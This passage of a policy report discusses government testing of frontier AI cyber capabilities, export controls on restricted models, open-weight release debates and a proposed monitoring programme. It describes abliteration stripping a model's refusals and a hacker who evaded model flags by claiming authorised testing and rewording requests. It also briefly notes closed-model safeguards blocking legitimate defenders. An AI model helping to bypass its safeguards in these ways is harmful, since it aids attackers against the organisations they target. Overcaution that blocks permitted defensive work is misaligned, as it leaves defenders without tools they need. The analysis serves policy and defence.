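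The NSA sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from the developers. That would deal with commercial pressure, but the assessors still wouldn't be independent of the government, because those centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

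Anthropic studied a competitor's model, GLM-5.3, and ended the study by asking governments to test the competitor's future models. Anyone with the weights can check much of the study. Anthropic used abliteration, which alters a model's weights to remove its refusals, and cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from over 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three tests. Other developers had published similarly altered versions within days of the model's release. Outsiders can't check Fasano and colleagues' comparison with Claude nearly as well, because nobody outside Anthropic can try abliteration on Claude.

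Independent groups have commercial ties too. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and Irregular tests models for leading laboratories. A company can limit outside evaluators' access or stop working with them, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The best protection is for several testers with different interests to publish on the same model, as CAISI, Anthropic, Epoch AI, Irregular and Japan's institute did with GLM-5.3.

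### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), but the department didn't publish it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the most likely legal basis is a 2018 law that lets the department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, if the export might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department regularly sends such letters about chip sales to particular buyers, but an order covering all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, was unprecedented.

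Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as Fable 5 without its cyber safeguards, which makes the government's worry more understandable. A good enough jailbreak of the public model would give an attacker something close to the restricted one. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor and replied that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (LBC, 2026).

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order. On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. It dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had added more safeguards, as the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports.

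The US government can evidently get a closed American model switched off worldwide within about a day, but it had no comparable power over GLM-5.2. The order also cut vetted defenders off from Mythos 5 for two weeks, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. Because the department never said what would count as safe enough, other developers couldn't learn much from the case. Some people suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out, since the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law, according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

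Anthropic's own decision to give Mythos 5 only to vetted customers may have kept that level of skill from ordinary attackers for about five months. GLM-5.2 was no substitute for Mythos 5, as it completed no exploits on ExploitBench in July. No open-weight model is known to have approached Mythos 5's score on that test until Kimi K3.1 Pro did in November. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) came close to the opposite view, that GLM-5.2 had made the restriction pointless, by arguing that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle.

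The confusion was partly due to timing. Axios reported in June that GLM-5.2 could match the agent skills of Opus 4.8. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber skill similar to that of the older Opus 4.6, but didn't publish this until 17 July, a month after the release and more than two weeks after the order ended.

### Delay the weights, or test them first?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3's launch by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The case for delaying such releases is that a developer can still publish a model later but can't take it back once it's out. Abliteration strengthens this case because it shows how little protection a model's trained refusals offer after release.

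The least cautious capable developer determines when open weights with a given cyber capability become available. If Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3's weights, it would have delayed that point by at most about ten weeks, because Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on exploit tests, on 5 November. Ten weeks would still have had some value, since it is half the time that defenders had between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. A longer delay would need several Chinese companies to agree, and probably the Chinese government as well.

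Kimi K3 didn't complete any exploits in July, but GLM-5.3, which came out a month later, could build them. Some critics think the alarm is overdone and cite K3's result, which was a fair point about K3 but doesn't hold for GLM-5.3.

Mandatory testing would burden developers less than a delay with no fixed end. Anthropic wants governments to test all sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors, and the Congressional Research Service lists a bill that would require evaluations of some models before deployment. AISI and CAISI produced a useful first assessment of K3 in only a week, so testing might be a small burden. But an American law wouldn't bind Z.ai, and someone would have to decide what happens when a model fails. The June order suggests that officials shouldn't make that decision without a published standard. Early testing would be worthwhile even without the power to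 block a release, because two weeks' notice of what a model can do is valuable to defenders.

### Restrict the frontier, or speed up defence?

Restricting access to the leading closed models gives chosen defenders a head start. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in this way, and under the executive order, the government would help choose which partners get access. Few people get this head start, and the government has published no criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to write criteria based on what an organisation does.

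Restriction also does little to stop ordinary crime. Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were by then no longer frontier models. He told the models he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. Uren thinks an open-weight model running on a local machine could now do the same work.

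Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made the broader case for preparing instead of restricting in an April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argued that the cost of reproducing a capability falls quickly, so stopping its spread would require increasingly intrusive control over who can use computers and for what. She would rather governments prepare during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide spread.

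This is the most convincing of the four positions, because better defences help against every model, including a stolen or secret one. Its weakness is that repairs can be slow. Open-source maintainers fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported, and some machines can't be patched for months. Defenders also need the buffer, so Toner's argument is compatible with restricting a new model for a few months while people make repairs.

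Funding is another problem. Trump's order told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found by AI and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, but it provided no new funds. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, hadn't specifically requested any for 2027.

Z.ai proposes to speed up defence differently, by giving everybody the tools. It promised to audit selected open-source projects, give defenders access to its models and add code auditing to its programming product. It also said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. That restriction works on Z.ai's own service, but the company can't verify people who run a downloaded copy.

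Its best evidence is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that the company fended off the attack with real effort and with open-weight models. The company says safeguards on closed models had blocked its engineers' requests, which is good evidence that defenders need a model that won't refuse them. But the engineers needed GLM-5.2 to read logs, not to build exploits. The case supports using open models to investigate attacks, but it is much weaker evidence that defenders needed the exploit skills that Z.ai released in August. A trusted-access scheme for closed models might have worked as well for Hugging Face, if the company had joined it before the attack.

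### A minimum monitoring programme

A government could cover the essentials with a fairly small team. The numbers below are a rough minimum, based on what testers managed in 2026.

| Part | Minimum | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 25, with half building new tests | AISI has more than enough; CAISI has little money and no permanent head |
| Access to closed models | 30 days before the first outside customer, filters off | Exists in part, and is voluntary |
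| Access to open weights | Two weeks before publication | Z.ai did this once, for chosen partners |
| Hardware | 32 H200 chips or the equivalent, rented or owned | CAISI already uses cloud servers it controls |
| Test suite | Fixed tasks, private tasks, an unsolved range and a retraining test | Mostly exists, but no regular retraining test |
| Reporting deadline | First findings 7 days after launch, full report after 30 | Testers have met it at times, but no rule requires it |
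| Triggers | Published in advance, with a named agency for each | OpenAI has its own; the NSA's is classified |

Half the staff should build tests because a hard one takes months to make and, as Zero Energy showed, new models may soon master it. The fixed tasks matter just as much, since only a test that stays the same can show whether the lag is changing. In July, NIST started a programme that evaluates models on data it keeps secret, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Private cyber tasks could work the same way. The retraining test would measure how cheaply someone can restore skills that a developer has removed.

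The amount of hardware a team needs depends on the size of the models it tests. Eight H200 chips hold about 1.1 terabytes, but Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so a model that large needs 16 chips. With 32, a team can test two such models at once.

Three triggers would be enough to start with:

- **A closed model solves a test that no earlier model could.** Within a week, the testers tell the national cyber agency and the makers of affected software, and publish a range of dates for when open-weight models will catch up.
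- **Sixty days remain before the earliest of those dates.** The cyber agency checks how many organisations have actually installed the important fixes, and sends money and people to those that haven't.
- **An open-weight model reaches the same level.** The agency issues a public alert within a week and tells operators to disconnect or isolate machines that they can't patch.

Zero Energy shows how tight this schedule is. GPT-6 Astra, the first model to solve it, came out in September, and the forecast range for open-weight models begins in January 2027. The check on installed fixes is already late, because it was due sixty days before January and AISI didn't publish its results until 1 December. Operators of machines that can't be patched by January should start isolating them now.
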